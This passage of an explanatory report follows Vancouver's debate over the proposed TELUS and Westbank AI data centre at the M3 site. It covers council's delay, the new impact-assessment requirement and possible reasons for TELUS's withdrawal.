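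Dominato's two main reasons, recorded in Vancouver City Council's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026), were that council had too much other business to finish that month and that a project with so many registered speakers deserved careful attention. The first reason is believable because council had already added several extra meeting days in July and cancelled a committee meeting to free up another.

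The delay also spared councillors a vote on an unpopular project about three months before the municipal election. Nothing in the minutes shows that this was a motive, though councillors must have been aware of it. M3's opponents got the delay Maloney had asked for, but not the assessment.

### The federal principles of September

On 3 September, between the July votes and the election, 23 companies signed federal principles for responsible data centre development. One aim is to protect electricity customers from paying for data centres through higher bills, as Kervin reported.

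Principles like these are usually voluntary, so a company that ignores them risks its reputation more than a penalty. They could not settle anything at M3, whether or not TELUS signed, because a federal document cannot change the zoning of a lot in Vancouver and a general promise to operate responsibly doesn't specify how loud the rooftop fans will be.

### The new council and the impact assessment

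The October election brought in a new mayor, Pete Fry, and a council much less friendly to the project. Hyslop (2026) reported in *Vancouver Council Leaps into Action on Campaign Promises* that councillors would begin with 10 motions based on commitments by COPE, OneCity and the Greens. In one of them, *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, Maloney (2026) claimed a "clear mandate" to pause some of the previous council's initiatives. That motion covered matters such as food delivery robots and did not mention data centres.

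Maloney brought back her data centre proposal separately, and council passed it unanimously on 18 November. Jäger (2026) reported in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks' of AI data* that staff must "urgently develop" a Bulk Data Storage Public Impact Requirement. In July, she had asked only for a report on how to develop one.

The requirement would make developers pay for a third-party assessment before any rezoning or permit. The table compares the topics the assessment must cover with what staff had already said about M3 in June. The last column gives examples of what a good assessment could add.

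| Topic | Existing rules and conditions for M3 | What an assessment could add |
|---|---|---|
| Water | The building by-law requires recirculation of cooling water | Expected use per year, including evaporation |
| Greenhouse gases | M3 must get its own heating from the city's low-carbon network | Emissions from electricity and backup generators |
| Air contaminants | No specific condition | Exhaust from testing and running the generators |
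| Noise | The noise by-law applies | Expected noise next door at night, with all equipment running |
| Heat | Westbank must show that it can deliver heat to the city network | Heat released outdoors in summer |
| Jobs | No condition | A comparison with other industrial uses of the land |

Councillor Solomon Yi-Kieran added an instruction for staff to define AI data centres separately from other data storage. The distinction is sensible, because a small storage facility has little in common with M3 at 26 MW. The definition may be hard to write, though, since an operator can put AI chips into a building first used for storage. A limit based on total power might suit a city worried about noise and heat better than the province's 10 per cent test for AI use.

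#### The case for and against

Maloney argued that data centres use more water and energy than many other industries while creating fewer jobs, and that most of the financial return goes to investors. The jobs argument is fairly strong for M3. If TELUS's 525 permanent jobs were divided among the three sites by power capacity, M3 would get about 90. An 89,000-square-foot office could hold over 400 people, at 200 square feet each. But the assessment would compare M3 with other industrial uses, which often employ fewer people than offices, and Westbank had described the site as underused.

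The best argument against a new requirement is that the city already has by-laws on noise and cooling water, and BC Hydro controls electricity. Staff had cited these rules in answering most of the complaints about M3. If the rules work, the assessment mainly adds cost and delay. But a by-law only sets a limit, and residents wanted to know before construction whether M3 would meet it. A noisy cooling system is much harder to fix once the computers are installed.

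Kris Krüg, who runs the BC AI Ecosystem Association, told council that people's concerns were legitimate but that Vancouver should still invest in local computing capacity. He proposed judging each project on whether its harm is acceptable and whether the public shares in the returns. The assessment would help with judging harm but less with judging public returns, because it covers jobs but not profits. Fees or larger developer contributions would address profits more directly, and Galea and Castaldo reported before the vote that the motion could lead to fees.

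The requirement has two possible weaknesses. First, the developer hires the assessor, who then has a reason to please the client, so the city would need to set the methods or have its own experts check the results. Second, the requirement may not include a limit on noise or water use at which council must refuse a project. Maloney's July text set none, and Jäger did not report one in the November version. Without a limit, two councils could reach opposite decisions from the same assessment.

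### TELUS withdraws

On 14 November, four days before the vote on the assessment, Daily Hive reported that TELUS was no longer involved in either Vancouver site. A TELUS spokesperson said the company had "decided not to proceed with co-developing" the two data centres with Westbank. Westbank confirmed this and said it was continuing under a new partnership.

TELUS gave no reason for withdrawing. Galea and Castaldo found two possible explanations, one from an unnamed source and one in the company's recent change of strategy.

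#### Local opposition

The source, whom Galea and Castaldo described only as familiar with the matter, said a lack of local support had made TELUS reconsider. Going ahead would have been challenging, though TELUS remained open to future opportunities at the sites.

The timing fits this account. TELUS withdrew within weeks of an election that brought in a less friendly council, when Maloney's motion was already on its way to a vote. The vote came after the withdrawal, so it cannot have caused it, but TELUS could easily have seen it coming. TELUS also sells phone and internet service to many of the people who were marching against it, so it had more to lose than a company without household customers in Vancouver.

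The account still comes from one unnamed person, whose interest in the matter is unknown. If that person works for TELUS or is close to it, blaming the public would be more comfortable than admitting that the company had announced a plan it could not afford. Westbank's decision to stay also casts doubt on public opposition as the explanation, since Westbank faces the same council and protesters yet says it has found partners willing to join.

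#### A change of strategy

Under Entwistle, TELUS planned to buy the GPUs itself. Dodig, who is cutting costs and debt, told analysts that TELUS could connect other developers' data centres to its fibre network and was assessing data-centre shells.

This would explain why TELUS gave up the Vancouver sites in particular. At M3, Westbank was providing the building, and TELUS was mainly going to supply the computing equipment and the service running on it. If TELUS no longer wanted to buy so many GPUs, it had much less to contribute. In Kamloops, TELUS already has its own building and can expand more cheaply.

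Galea and Castaldo wrote that data centres had become more central to TELUS's plans under Dodig, and TELUS says it is looking for more sites, so the change of strategy does not show that the company had lost interest in AI. It would not casually abandon two sites that came with a developer and some secured power. Something about these sites, or the terms on which TELUS would have used them, must have deterred it.

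Westbank's involvement may have been among the terms at issue. Daily Hive has reported that a court appointed a receiver, who takes control of a property on behalf of creditors, for another Westbank site in downtown Vancouver. There is no direct evidence that this influenced TELUS, but it would be an ordinary reason for caution before signing a long agreement, and TELUS said it would not co-develop the sites "with Westbank".

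#### Can the evidence separate them?

The two explanations are hard to separate because each makes the other more likely. Opposition causes delay, and delay is more costly for a company that is trying to reduce its debt. TELUS might have waited a year or two for the new council if it had been richer, or kept M3 and rented the space to other companies if the zoning had already been approved. Under either explanation, it would be expected to keep Kamloops, which is cheaper and outside Vancouver.

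The new strategy probably made TELUS less willing to spend heavily on the Vancouver sites, and the opposition probably made it easy to leave. This is an inference from timing and incentives. The evidence does not show which came first or whether either alone would have led TELUS to withdraw.

TELUS's next projects should help show whether it left Vancouver mainly because of local opposition or its change of strategy. If it fills a large site in another city with its own GPUs, local opposition was probably the main reason. If it builds only shells, sells fibre connections, or returns to M3 as the fibre supplier, the change of strategy probably mattered more.

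### What remains of the project

TELUS plans to expand its existing Kamloops data centre to 20 MW by the end of 2028. That would run about 8,000 GPUs at the original plan's average power per GPU. If TELUS rents out some of the space, the number will depend on its tenants.

TELUS is also considering partners and locations elsewhere in British Columbia. It has not named any, but in November it promised to share more details of its strategy in the coming months. The province's limits on power for new data centres will narrow its choices, so it may prefer a site where another developer already has a power connection.

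Westbank's application for M3 is still before the city. In late November, *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns of Vancouver’s looming AI data* (Dellplain, 2026) reported that another round of public consultation was approaching. Westbank will probably have to commission an impact assessment if staff finish the new requirement before council decides on M3. Pushing for an earlier decision would be risky, since the councillors who would vote on the rezoning have all just supported the assessment.

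Westbank says the 150 West Georgia project is also continuing. The new requirement covers permits as well as rezonings, so it could apply even if the site does not need rezoning.

Westbank has not named its new partners, but it told BetaKit that it has already chosen them, that they are Canadian and that they "will meet sovereignty requirements" (Nichols, 2026, *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*). The sovereignty claim is impossible to check without knowing who would own and run the GPUs and what business the partners do in the United States. Westbank expected to announce the partnership within months.

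TELUS's departure did not satisfy the opponents. Lowan welcomed it but said the BC Greens would keep pushing for a moratorium until the new provincial government regulates data centres. She wants to require a public hearing before any major data centre is approved, so that council could no longer legally skip one as it did for M3.

#### The MOU

Solomon's office referred questions about the withdrawal to TELUS and said Ottawa was still committed to building compute capacity in Canada. It called the MOU a framework but did not say whether the agreement had ended or still covered the Vancouver sites. According to Galea and Castaldo, Entwistle and Solomon said at the May announcement that the two sides had already signed it.

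TELUS says it is still working with both governments and aligning its plans with the federal initiative. Kamloops alone has a fifth of the initiative's 100 MW threshold. Because ISED counts a project's total planned capacity, TELUS could qualify again by adding more than 80 MW at other sites. ISED could also let the smaller project stay, since a non-binding MOU is easy to keep in place.
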